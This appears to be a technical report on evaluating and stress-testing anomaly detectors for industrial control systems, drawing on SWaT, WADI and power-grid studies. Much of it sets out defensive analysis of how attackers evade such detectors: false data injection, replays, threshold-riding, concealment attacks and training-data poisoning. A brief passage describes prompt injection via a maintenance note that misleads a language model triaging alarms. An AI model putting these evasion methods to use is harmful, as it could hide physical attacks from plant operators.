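In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on SWaT data. The table shows four of them. The last column gives each detector's largest drop in F1 when the researchers contaminated the training data, in most cases by adding attack samples labelled as normal.

| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Training time | Largest loss |
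|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.881 | 140 s | 0.442 |
| Comparison with nearest neighbours (LOF) | 0.876 | 37 s | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 117 s | 0.302 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 1.5 s | 0.045 |

The neural networks score 0.05 to 0.07 higher than PCA, although the recurrent network was tested on a different split, so its score is not strictly comparable. The difference is also small compared with the effect of the evaluation method. On the same SWaT data, PCA's F1 is 0.35 in *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), 0.65 in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) and 0.88 in the review *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*.

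Blakely's results from the real sodium loop favour simple methods much more strongly. With false alarms limited to 0.1% of samples, the best classical detector found nearly all altered samples in seven of nine kinds of attack. The neural networks found at most 12% in any of them. On the simulator, they had found about 90% or more in two of seven kinds of attack. Blakely did not tune the networks for either plant, which may have lowered their detection rates. The loop also ran steadily almost all the time, with no startups or shutdowns in the record. Blakely expects neural networks to outperform classical detectors in plants that often start, stop or change products, where a fixed statistical description of normal operation no longer fits.

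Basic PCA also processes each moment separately. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins* gives this as the reason PCA found only 53% of the attack samples at SWaT and missed attacks that developed gradually. A cumulative sum of PCA's errors might detect some of the missed attacks.

Computing time is a weak argument against neural networks, since they trained in minutes and Blakely found that they scored data about as fast as the classical methods. The slow detectors were those that learn a graph of causes and effects, one of which could not finish training on 20 channels in half an hour. The larger burden of any learned detector is the time engineers spend retraining and rechecking it at each plant and after each change. It makes sense to start with range limits, invariants, a cumulative sum on physical residuals and PCA, and to add a neural network only if it finds attacks in the plant's own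 data that these methods miss.

### Training periods and planned changes

The training data should cover all normal operating conditions. Blakely kept all operating states in the data because a detector trained only on the most common one will flag the others as attacks. For the water works, this suggests using at least a full year of data, including storms, cold spells, filter cleaning and tests of the trip.

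The training data should also contain no attacks. In Ozbek and colleagues' tests, attack samples amounting to 1% of the normal data halved the recurrent autoencoder's F1, from 0.88 to 0.44. Boggia and colleagues found a smaller effect in a water-quality data set with 1.4% anomalous training samples. Their transformer's score fell from 0.76 to 0.63, and training with a different error measure raised it to 0.70. Intruders may have been inside the larger Polish plant for nine months, so recent data is not necessarily clean. Staff can compare it with laboratory samples and maintenance records before training, and PCA is a safer choice if they still doubt the data.

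A new pump or a recalibrated sensor changes the relationships that the detector has learned, which causes false alarms. Switching the detector off during the work would make an attack easier to hide, and people already tend to blame contractors for anything odd, as they did in Poland. It is better to register the change in advance, label alarms from the affected sensors as possibly related to it, and keep the fixed limits active. After the work, engineers collect new data, check it by hand, retrain the detector and run the old and new versions side by side for a while.

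Routine actions, such as turning on a pump, can change which sensor readings are normal. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) presents a detector that learns a separate normal range for each combination of actuator states, so a flow that is normal with the pump on raises an alarm with the pump off. However, ten on-off devices have 1,024 possible combinations, and the training data may include few or no examples of many of them.

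### Setting the threshold

Engineers should set the threshold using normal data that the model has not trained on. A neural network reproduces its training data with smaller errors than it makes on new data, so a threshold based on the training errors would be too low and cause too many false alarms. Engineers should start from the number of false alarms the staff can investigate each day. Blakely's limit of 0.1% allows about three a day for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds.

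Very large errors are rare in normal data, which makes a strict threshold hard to estimate. The peak-over-threshold method fits a statistical curve to the largest errors on record and extrapolates from it to set the threshold. Engineers can instead tune the threshold to recorded attacks, but few plants have any, and the tuned threshold may suit only those attacks.

With many sensors, engineers must also decide how to combine the errors. Boggia and colleagues compared averaging them, raising an alarm if any sensor exceeds its threshold, and raising one only if at least half do. The "any" rule generally worked best for short anomalies, which may affect only one sensor, and the other two for long ones. But false alarms add up under the "any" rule. If each of 50 sensors independently gives a false alarm in 0.1% of samples, the plant gets one in 4.9% of samples, so the individual thresholds have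 to be much stricter.

### Telling operators what is wrong

An operator can do little with only an anomaly score of 0.93. Most of the detectors described here calculate an error for each sensor before combining them, so they can show which sensors contributed most to the score. The sensor with the largest error is the first one to check, but its reading may be correct. In a reconstruction model, a false flow reading can also distort the reconstructed pump speed, so an accurate pump speed sensor may appear to be wrong.

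The alarm should therefore show the few readings that differ most from what the detector expected, the expected values, and when the difference began. At the water works, it might show that the concentration sensor reads 2.0 milligrams per litre although pump speed and flow imply 1.4, and that the gap appeared at 2:10 a.m. It might also include an instruction to weigh the chemical container, so that operators can check the reading within minutes without trusting the detector.

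### Vehicles and power grids

A car's control units commonly share a network where messages carry no proof of who sent them. Many messages repeat at fixed intervals, so an extra or early one is a useful sign of intrusion. The detector has to run on a small processor and decide within a fraction of a second. A false-alarm rate that one plant could tolerate would be a problem across a million cars.

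Power grids have many redundant measurements related by the network's equations, so operators can estimate the state of the whole grid and check each measurement against that estimate. The traditional check uses measurements from one moment at a time. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) applies the cumulative-sum rule to individual measurements, with *b* and *τ* chosen from past residuals. This makes small, persistent deviations easier to detect and shows where they occur.

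### Language models for sorting alerts

A language model can group alarms that probably share a cause, look up planned maintenance and describe the problem in plain words. In *System-aware contextual digital twin*, a statistical detector finds the anomaly, and a language model uses the detector's result and the device states to suggest a diagnosis. The published detection scores measure only the detector, so they don't show whether the diagnoses are right or help operators work faster.

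Prompt injection is also a risk here. For example, an attacker could write a maintenance note that describes an alarm as a known sensor fault. The model should therefore be able to comment on alarms and suggest an order for reviewing them, but not close or hide them.

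## Measuring whether a detector is good enough

Before relying on a detector, an operator needs to know how many attacks it would miss, how quickly it raises an alarm and how often it raises a false one. Published scores rarely measure these directly. Many come from the same two sets of recordings, and how researchers count detected attacks can change a score more than the choice of detector.

### SWaT and WADI

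*PhaseNet++* (Bommireddy, Bandaru and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard data set from SWaT, the small water treatment plant in Singapore. It contains readings from 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days in which researchers carried out 36 attacks. Detectors are usually trained only on the normal days and tested on the days with attacks. The test recording has 449,920 samples, of which 54,584 (12.1%) were recorded during attacks, according to *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026).

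WADI comes from a testbed for water distribution and has 14 days of normal data. Boggia and colleagues list 127 channels and 14 attack sequences, which make up 5.8% of the test samples. They count 35 sequences in SWaT instead of 36 attacks, perhaps because two attacks had no gap between them and were counted as one.

These recordings let researchers compare detectors on the same physical process, but they are a poor guide to how well a detector would work in a real plant. Seven days include no change of season and little maintenance, which makes them too short for estimating how many false alarms a detector would raise in a year. Researchers also chose the attacks without adapting them to the detectors that others later tested. There are also few attacks. Even if SWaT's 35 sequences were a random sample of real attacks, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that a detector that caught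 all of them would catch more than about 92% of real attacks. For WADI's 14, the figure is 81%.

A detector described as "tested on SWaT" may also have had very little testing. *Systematic Integration* examined four attack scenarios in the first 1,400 samples, or 0.3% of the test recording, and used a longer stretch only to check stability.

### Counting samples, attacks and alarms

Most papers score a detector sample by sample. If *TP* is the number of attack samples with an alarm, *FP* the number of normal samples with an alarm and *FN* the number of attack samples without one, then:

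- precision *P* = *TP*/(*TP* + *FP*), the share of alarms that are genuine
- recall *R* = *TP*/(*TP* + *FN*), the share of attack samples that raise an alarm
- F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high

Accuracy, the share of all samples classified correctly, does not show whether a detector catches attacks. A detector that never raises an alarm is 88% accurate on the SWaT dataset, because 88% of the samples are normal. *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (Lenz, Raab and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector with an accuracy of 0.77 and a recall, the share of attack samples detected, of 0.00. The paper compares ways to sort continuous readings into categories, and the best way depended on the measure used.

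A less obvious weakness of F1 is that one long attack can dominate the score. In SWaT, a single attack contains 35,900 of the attack samples, about two thirds of the total. A detector that caught this attack completely, missed the other 34 and never gave a false alarm would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.66 and an F1 of 0.79, which is higher than the F1 of several published neural networks.

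An operator therefore needs measures that count attacks and alarms instead of samples:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Event recall | Attacks with at least one alarm, divided by all attacks |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of an attack to the first alarm |
| False alarms per day | Separate alarms outside any attack, with an unbroken run of alarm samples counted as one |

The detector that caught only the long attack has an event recall of 3%. None of the three measures is enough alone, because a detector that constantly raises alarms catches every attack without delay. Lenz and colleagues used a language model as a detector, but it needed too much memory to monitor all of SWaT at once. When they gave it one part of the process at a time, it raised alarms almost constantly in all but one part.

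When one warning per attack is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends an F-score that combines event recall with sample-based precision. This single figure can be used to rank detectors, but it doesn't show the delay or the daily number of alarms, which determine whether staff can work with the detector.

### How point adjustment rewards guessing

Many of the highest published scores rely on point adjustment. If a detector raises an alarm at any moment during an attack, the scoring program marks every sample of that attack as detected before calculating precision and recall. This is reasonable because an operator who gets one alarm can look at the data and find the rest of the attack. But the adjustment turns one hit into thousands of correct samples, while each false alarm still counts as a single sample. In a small example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series*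 (2022), it raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without any change to the detector.

A detector that ignores the plant and raises an alarm at random in 1% of samples would produce about 3,950 false alarm samples on SWaT. It would have a 64% chance of raising an alarm during the shortest attack, which lasts 101 samples, and would almost certainly do so during the long ones. After adjustment, it would get credit for nearly all 54,584 attack samples, so its precision would be about 0.93 and its F1 about 0.96, compared with an F1 of 0.02 without adjustment.

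*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2021) found that random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.969 on the real SWaT data and 0.965 on the real WADI data, as good as or better than the best published methods. Without the adjustment, their F1 was 0.216 and 0.109, the same as a detector that always raises an alarm would get. An adjusted F1 of 0.95 is therefore no evidence that a detector works.

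Researchers have proposed several fixes. Kim and colleagues count every sample in an attack as detected only if the detector flags at least *K*% of them, a rule called PA%K. Others give credit only for an alarm within the first *k* samples of an attack, which penalises late detection. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) counts each attack as one event whatever its length, so detecting a long attack can no longer outweigh false alarms in the score.

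Lyu (2026) tested the replacements in *Did We Actually Fix It?* by using them to score random detectors on six datasets, which did not include SWaT or WADI. On the largest dataset, which has 250 recordings, Lyu counted how often a random detector reached at least 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors.

| Measure | One random attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards alarms close to an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
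| Area under the ROC curve (recall against false-positive rate) | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K with *K* = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |

A random detector is unlikely to score well on any of the replacement measures in a single run, but scores can mislead when researchers run a detector many times with different random starting values and publish the best result. Measures based on precision are less vulnerable to this because a random detector's precision stays close to the share of anomalous samples, which is tiny in these recordings. A buyer should therefore ask for precision and recall from a single run, or for the results of every run.

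### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

A detector's precision depends on how common attacks are, so even a correctly calculated precision from a test recording does not carry over to a plant. Suppose a detector makes one decision a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of normal minutes. Suppose also that the plant suffers one 60-minute attack a year, and that the detector raises an alarm in 95% of those minutes.

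| | Calculation | Minutes a year |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 0.001 × 525,540 normal minutes | 526 |
| True alarms | 0.95 × 60 attack minutes | 57 |

The precision is 57/(57 + 526), or about 10%. If 12.1% of all minutes were under attack, as in SWaT, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. If the attack came only once in ten years, its precision would average about 1%.

For the operator, the share of alarms that are real could be far below 10%, because the 57 true alarm minutes belong to one attack, while each of the 526 false ones could be a separate alarm, about ten a week. Staff would then investigate more than 500 false alarms for each real one. At 20 minutes each, that would take 175 hours a year, and people who have found nothing 500 times are likely to look less carefully the next time.

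To make half of the alarm minutes genuine, the detector would have to cut its false-positive rate to about 0.011%, or one normal minute in 9,200. Requiring three alarm minutes in a row could reduce false alarms, but only a trial at the plant can show by how much. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 2,000 years, but they tend to come in runs because a fouled sensor stays fouled. The rule also delays every true alarm by two minutes.

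A detector with low precision can still be useful. Ten alarms a week may be acceptable if a technician can resolve each one in minutes, for instance by weighing the chemical container at the water works. That rate would be unacceptable if each alarm stopped the pump.

### Two recent results and their protocols

Two 2026 studies show how much a reader must know to interpret an F1 score. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* presents a detector that predicts the plant's readings and compares the recent spread of its prediction errors with their normal spread. PhaseNet++ is a neural network that also examines the timing between sensors. Both studies set their thresholds on normal data so that about 1% of decisions would be false alarms.

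| | Digital twin, SWaT | Digital twin, WADI | PhaseNet++, SWaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.910 | 0.785 | 0.901 |
| Recall | 0.766 | 0.505 | 0.919 |
| F1 | 0.832 | 0.615 | 0.910 |
| Unit counted | Samples | Samples | Blocks of about 100 samples |
| Share under attack | 12% | 6% | 21% |
| Point adjustment | Not stated | Not stated | None |

The digital twin's designers give two reasons for its lower score on WADI. Three of the 15 attacks they count in WADI changed readings by less than the normal noise, and WADI's residuals are further from the bell curve that the method assumes. The three faint attacks alone can hardly explain the low recall, because the detector missed half of the attack samples. By Boggia and colleagues' figures, three attacks could make up half of the samples only if all three were close to the longest in the data set. The detector probably missed many samples from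 the other attacks too.

On SWaT, the twin's precision and recall imply false alarms in about 1% of normal samples, in line with its threshold. At one sample a second, that is roughly 15 minutes of false alarms a day. The twin's F1 is only 0.007 higher than that of TranAD, a transformer, so its speed may be the better argument for it. It takes 0.12 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor, compared with 75 for TranAD. The paper reports detection delays for only one attack, a slow one on a water level, which the twin detected after 43.5 seconds and TranAD after 88.

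PhaseNet++ has the higher F1, but the scores are not comparable. A block counts as an attack if any of its samples does, and the larger share of attacks in the test raises precision. The published figures also contradict each other. Bommireddy and colleagues report that the network classified 94.66% of the 2,080 normal blocks correctly, which leaves 111 false alarms. With 502 of 546 attack blocks detected, precision would be 0.82 instead of the published 0.90, and F1 would be 0.87. At that rate, the network would raise about 46 false alarms a day.

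The paper also lists 1.39 million normal samples, although seven days of recording at one sample per second would produce only 604,800. If some recordings appear twice, the network may have trained on copies of its test data, which would make false alarms look rarer than they are.

Like PCA, the DAGMM method has published scores on SWaT that vary widely. In the earlier results that Bommireddy and colleagues collected, its F1 is 0.39 in one paper and 0.70 in another, which used point adjustment and a different way of setting the threshold.

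### Attacks that were not in the training data

Supervised detectors learn from labelled examples of both attacks and normal operation. Their published detection rates are often nearly perfect, but they are usually tested on the same types of attack they were trained on. In 2022, researchers trained several published methods of this kind on data that left out some types of attack. The detection rate for some of the omitted types dropped to between 3.2% and 14.7%.

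The drop is not surprising, because a supervised model learns what separates the attacks it has seen from normal operation. A new attack may differ from normal operation in a way the model learned to ignore. Attackers can use new attacks, so the rate for types omitted from training matters more for a plant.

More examples would help, but few plants can supply them. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) found that supervised detectors need extensive attack data, which is impractical to record and label in a working plant. PETRAS's industry guidelines, *Machine Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), advise companies to look first at detectors that need few or no labelled examples, because these can also detect new attacks.

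Detectors trained only on normal data have a related problem, because without recorded attacks, engineers cannot tell which settings detect attacks best. Wolsing and colleagues identify this as the other main obstacle to deployment.

### Evidence from operating plants

The strongest evidence would come from detectors that have run for months in working plants, with a record of every alarm and its cause. None of the studies above provides this, since they used testbeds, simulations or stored recordings. Wolsing and colleagues write that industrial intrusion detectors are rarely deployed, and suggest that scarce training data and the difficulty of choosing settings may be among the reasons.

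Suppliers have data from their customers, but buyers should treat suppliers' figures with care. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* points out that plant operators cannot know which measure a supplier optimised its product for. Even an honest supplier's record of successful detections is incomplete, because nobody can count the attacks that went unnoticed. The Triton and Polish attacks provide no evidence of how well detectors that watch the physical process work, because neither attack tested one.

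Conditions in a plant can also differ from the recordings. Lenz and colleagues simulated a plant whose devices exchanged messages every 46 milliseconds on average. The standard deviation of the interval was 0.37 milliseconds over a cable and about 1.5 milliseconds over a disturbed radio link, although the average hardly changed. A detector that learned the cable's timing could mistake radio interference for an attack.

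The missing evidence is easier to get for false alarms than for missed attacks. Any plant can count false alarms by running a detector silently for a few months. To measure how many attacks a detector misses, someone has to stage attacks, preferably on equipment where they can do no harm. Zhou and colleagues report that operators usually give their security contractors access to test facilities that run the same control logic as the plant.

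### An acceptance test

An operator can combine a silent trial in the plant with staged attacks in such a facility. The figures below are suggestions for the water works, and the statistical claims use 95% confidence. The supplier freezes the model and the threshold before the test begins.

| Part | What happens | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The detector runs on live data for 12 weeks, including filter cleaning, a sensor calibration and a test of the trip | At most 6 false alarms, which supports a rate below one a week |
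| Staged attacks | People independent of the supplier carry out attacks that they have not disclosed to it | None missed in 29, or one in 46, which supports an event recall above 90% |
| Delay | Staff time the first alarm in each staged attack | Every alarm comes early enough for staff to prevent harm |
| New types of attack | If the detector trained on attacks, the supplier retrains it once for each type, leaving that type out | At least 90% of the attacks of each omitted type detected |
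| Harmless disturbances | Staff disturb a radio link, restart a pump and run the plant in an unusual but permitted state | No alarm that staff cannot explain within 15 minutes |
| Comparison | Range limits, PCA, an untrained copy of the model and random alarms go through the same scoring | The detector finds attacks that range limits and PCA miss, and the untrained copy and random alarms fail |

The attacks should vary in type, size and duration, and some should keep every reading within its usual range. Testing with twenty-nine versions of the same attack would reveal little about how well the detector catches others. Even with variety, the 90% applies only to attacks like the ones staged, because nobody can randomly sample future attacks.

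The detector has to pass every part of the test at the same threshold. Otherwise, a supplier could use a sensitive setting for the staged attacks and a tolerant one for the silent trial. Staff should also investigate each alarm in the silent trial before calling it false, because an intruder may already be in the network.

Twelve weeks cannot cover a year of weather, so the works could accept the detector provisionally and keep counting false alarms through the first winter and summer. Help Net Security suggests asking suppliers how their product behaves in process conditions it has not encountered before. The works will be able to observe this during the first cold spell.

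A retrained model from the supplier is in effect a new detector. To avoid waiting another 12 weeks each time, the works can store the data from the trial and the staged attacks and replay it to every new version, which takes hours. The supplier should never receive these recordings, because it could use them to tune the next version to pass.

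## Testing a detector against attackers who try to evade it

The staged attacks in an acceptance test show how well a detector catches attackers who have not studied it. An attacker who has studied it can design an attack that scores below the alarm threshold. Such a stealthy attack has to be tailored to a particular detector, so recordings made before the detector existed, such as those from SWaT, cannot show how well it would catch one. Testers have to design the attack themselves, after deciding what the attacker knows and controls.

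### What the attacker knows and controls

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) classifies attackers by the readings they can see and falsify, the plant data they have recorded and what they know about the detector. The table adds attackers' influence over the training data.

| Assumption | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
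|---|---|---|
| Readings they can falsify | Those from one PLC | All |
| Readings they can see | Those from one PLC | All |
| Detector's design | Know only that it is a learned model | Have an exact copy |
| Alarm threshold | Unknown | Known |
| Recorded normal data | A few hours | The whole archive |
| Training data | Cannot change it | Can add or alter records |

The effect of a false reading also depends on where the attacker inserts it. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) point out in *No Need to Know Physics* that a false reading sent to a controller changes what the controller does and can cause harm directly. A reading falsified between the controller and the detector only hides harm that the attacker causes by other means. Connecting the detector to the field network, as recommended earlier, makes it harder to hide harm this way.

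Testers should start with the strongest attacker and then remove one advantage at a time. If a detector works only while its threshold is secret, intruders may be able to evade it after finding the threshold in stolen documents.

### False data that leaves the residual unchanged

The classic result on stealthy attacks comes from power grids. Grid operators estimate the state of the grid, such as the voltage angle at each node, from more meter readings than they strictly need. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, start from the usual linear model:

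*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of readings, *x* the unknown state and *e* the measurement errors. The matrix *H* describes how each reading depends on the state, and is determined by the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The control centre calculates the estimate *x̂* = *Kz*, where *K* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W* and *W* gives more weight to accurate meters. The centre raises an alarm if the residual *z* − *Hx̂* is too large.

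Suppose an attacker adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any error they want in the estimated state. Multiplying *K* by *H* gives the identity matrix, so *KHc* = *c*, and therefore:

- the new estimate is *K*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*
- the new residual is *z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The attack shifts the estimate by *c* but leaves the residual unchanged, so lowering the threshold would not help detect it.

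For example, suppose meter 1 reads *x*₁, meter 2 reads *x*₂ and meter 3 reads the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂. If the true state is (5, 3) and there is no noise, the readings are 5, 3 and 2.

| Attack | Readings | Estimated state | Size of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 2 | (5, 3) | 0 |
| Meter 1 raised by 1 | 6, 3, 2 | (5.67, 3.33) | 0.58 |
| Meters 1 and 3 raised by 1 | 6, 3, 3 | (6, 3) | 0 |

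The last attack uses *c* = (1, 0), which gives *a* = (1, 0, 1). The readings agree perfectly with each other because 6 − 3 = 3, but they don't match the grid's actual state.

The attacker needs write access to the right meters and has to know *H*, which changes with maintenance and outages. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could introduce some undetected error by altering only four well-chosen meters. Shifting one chosen state variable by a chosen amount required about ten meters in most cases. With write access to a random 30% of the meters, an attack was possible in about 60% of trials. However, *Partial grid false data injection attacks against state estimation* (Margossian, Sayed and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker who knows only one section of the grid can still carry out an undetectable attack.

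The proof applies to the linear model, which approximates a real grid. The real equations are nonlinear, so the same false data would leave some trace, and experienced operators might notice that something was wrong.

Protected sensors block the attack by forcing parts of *a* to be zero. If nobody can falsify meters 1 and 2 in the example, *c* must be (0, 0) and no attack remains. Protecting any two of the three meters is enough. Protecting only meter 1 is not, because the attacker can still shift *x*₂ by raising meter 2 and lowering meter 3. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves that, in general, protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient. Such a set contains just enough independent readings to determine the whole state. In the test grid, that is about 300 of the 1,122 meters.

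*Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation* (Deng, Xiao and Lu, 2015) calls it "a very strong assumption" that any meter can be protected absolutely, and treats protection as depending on how much the defender spends on each meter. Partial protection still has some value. In simulations from *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023), telling the detector which sensors were secured raised the probability of detection by up to 30% at the same false-alarm rate.

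### Replays and attacks just below the threshold

An attacker who lacks a model of the plant can replay old readings. These are consistent with each other because they are genuine, but they may not match current conditions. The readings can jump when the replay starts or ends, and any sensor the attacker does not control still shows the plant's current state. If the attacker replayed the water works' flow readings from a dry day last week, a separately wired tank gauge would show the level changing at a different rate than those readings imply.

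An attacker who knows the detector can instead falsify readings by as much as the threshold allows. Under the earlier cumulative-sum rule, with an allowance *b* of 0.5 and a threshold *τ* of 5, the attacker can make one residual 5.5, which brings the sum exactly to the threshold, and then keep every later residual at 0.5 to hold it there. Against a single-sample test with a limit of 2, they can make every residual 2. If each prediction starts from the previous, falsified reading, these errors add up, and after 100 samples the reading is wrong by 55 under the cumulative-sum rule and by 200 under the single-sample test.

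This attacker is never detected, so the detection rate is zero at every threshold and cannot be used to compare detectors. Urbina and colleagues instead propose plotting two measures, the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause in a quantity that matters for safety, and the average time between false alarms. A detector is better if it limits the attacker to a smaller deviation for the same average time between false alarms.

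They applied this to a tank at SWaT. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so to cause an overflow an attacker has to make the reported level 0.3 metres lower than the real one. A single-sample test could prevent this only if its threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. A cumulative test prevented the overflow with one false alarm every 170 minutes.

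That is more than eight false alarms a day, far above the one a week suggested for the water works. The estimate is rough because it comes from an eight-hour run, which would contain only about three false alarms at this rate. The comparison between the tests is more convincing than this figure.

In the same plant's acid-dosing stage, the detector could only delay the damage. If it used a linear model, an undetected attacker could push the pH below 5, where the acid harms filters and pipes, in under three minutes. With the best nonlinear model, the attacker needed over five minutes. The extra time helps only if some other protection acts during it.

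Urbina and colleagues also found that attackers can falsify a sensor undetected more easily than they can misuse an actuator, because they cannot predict exactly how the plant will respond to a false command. The plant's ordinary controller can limit what a stealthy attack on an actuator achieves if it corrects accumulated errors, so changing the controller may sometimes reduce the damage more than changing the detector.

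### Concealment attacks on learned detectors

Attackers can search for readings that a learned detector accepts, even though it has no simple matrix *H* to exploit. Erba and colleagues tested this on an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct its input. They used data from WADI and from BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 sensors. In each case the physical attack was already under way, and they falsified the detector's data to hide it.

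The study compared replay with two other attack methods. In one, the attacker had a copy of the detector and adjusted the readings until the detector's error was small enough to evade detection. In the other, the attacker knew only that the detector was a learned model, and trained a network on normal data to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. The table shows recall, the share of attack samples the detector caught.

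| Concealment | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay, all sensors | 0 | 0.07 |
| Copy of the detector, all sensors | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Normal data only, all sensors | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Replay, sensors of one PLC | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Copy of the detector, sensors of one PLC | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Normal data only, sensors of one PLC | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Defenders should not rely on Erba and colleagues' conclusion that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings. They reason that the replayed readings would otherwise be inconsistent with those from the other sensors, but their own results are mixed. On BATADAL, replaying a partial set of sensors often raised more alarms than not hiding the attack at all, although replaying those of a single PLC cut recall from 0.60 to 0.36. On WADI, replaying as few as three well-chosen sensors could lower recall.

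Sixteen hours of recorded normal data were enough to train the attacker's network for WADI, and the method also worked against two other types of neural network. In a live test at the WADI plant, where the attacker controlled all the readings, the detector caught four of five physical attacks when they were not concealed and none when they were.

Simpler detectors were not much harder to evade. Erba and Tippenhauer tested four that use no deep learning, and three failed to flag crude forgeries such as a constant value.

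| Detector | Recall without concealment | With constant values | With a full replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of one sensor over time | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Process invariants | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Forecast of one sensor with a cumulative sum | 0.28 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Classifier using several sensors at two times | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The invariants failed because many of them apply only when something changes. If every reading stays constant, no rule is triggered. Falsifying 4 of 43 sensors reduced this detector's recall to 0.014. A person would probably notice the flat lines, so a simple check for frozen signals should run alongside any of these detectors.

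The classifier resisted evasion because it compared three sensors with each other and with their values 100 steps earlier. Only a replay of all three sensors defeated it, and its recall was still 0.77 when two were replayed. However, its task was easier than the others' because it used simulated data and had attack examples in its training set. Erba and Tippenhauer also had to rebuild two of the other detectors from their published descriptions. For both reasons, the four rows are not a fair ranking of the methods.

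Later attacks need to falsify fewer sensors or evade detectors in other ways. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites work by Zizzo and colleagues, who hid attacks at SWaT from a recurrent network by falsifying an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors. The paper's own attack alters the timing of messages reaching a network-based detector but not their contents, so checking that the values are authentic would not stop it. In *Baiting AI* (2026), an attacker trained by machine learning evades several types of neural network by imitating normal behaviour and attacking when an alarm is least likely.

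### Blind spots that random tests miss

Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, extend the power-grid idea to learned models. They ask how much evidence an attacker must leave in the detector for each unit of harm. For small changes *b* to the readings under the attacker's control, let *Jb* be the resulting change in the detector's residual and *u*ᵀ*b* the resulting harm. Their margin is:

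Γ = the smallest size of *Jb* among all changes with *u*ᵀ*b* = 1

When the margin is zero, the detector has a blind spot, as with *a* = *Hc* in the grid. Suppose two readings affect the dose equally, but the residual changes only a tenth as much in response to the second. An attack through the second reading then has a tenth of the margin, although a test that measured only the effect on the dose would rate both readings the same.

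Chebolu and colleagues tested detectors against evasion on a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels and models that judged the condition of its parts. One PCA detector caught 82.8% of random corruptions of single channels. But when they examined groups of one to four channels, it had a blind spot in 64.7% of the combinations of channel group and model. A detector that used all the available residuals had none. The high score on random corruption is therefore weak evidence that the first detector would catch an attacker who controls several channels and knows which output to change.

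The margin also helps testers decide which cases to check first. Among the ten cases with the lowest margin, a median of four were real failures, compared with two when cases were ranked by distance to the alarm threshold and zero when they were in random order. Ranking simply by how strongly the readings affect the output did about as well as ranking by margin. The margin holds only for small changes, so testers still have to confirm each suspected failure with a complete attack.

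### When the detector learns the attack as normal

An attacker who can tamper with the archived training data may not need to evade the detector later. Ozbek and colleagues contaminated SWaT training data in three ways, in amounts equal to 1, 3, 5 and 10% of the normal data. They added random attack samples labelled as normal, added the attack samples closest to the average normal state, or added random noise to some of the normal samples.

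Noise had little effect. Random attack samples generally did the most damage and did it earliest. Recurrent and ordinary autoencoders, LOF and PCA are discussed above, and the table shows the lowest F1 for each of the other seven detectors in any contaminated condition.

| Detector | F1, clean data | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Angles to nearby samples (ABOD) | 0.874 | 0.200 |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest sample (KNN) | 0.848 | 0.200 |
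| Boundary around normal data (one-class SVM) | 0.814 | 0.746 |
| Histogram of each reading (HBOS) | 0.771 | 0.764 |
| Distance to clusters (CBLOF) | 0.754 | 0.572 |
| Random splits of the data (isolation forest) | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Distance from a robust average (MCD) | 0.726 | 0.600 |

An F1 of 0.20 is slightly worse than a detector would get by always raising an alarm. For ABOD and KNN, most of the drop came with only 1% contamination, which lowered their F1 to 0.31 and 0.34. Both score a sample by comparing it with its neighbours, so a few attack samples in the training data make similar attacks look normal.

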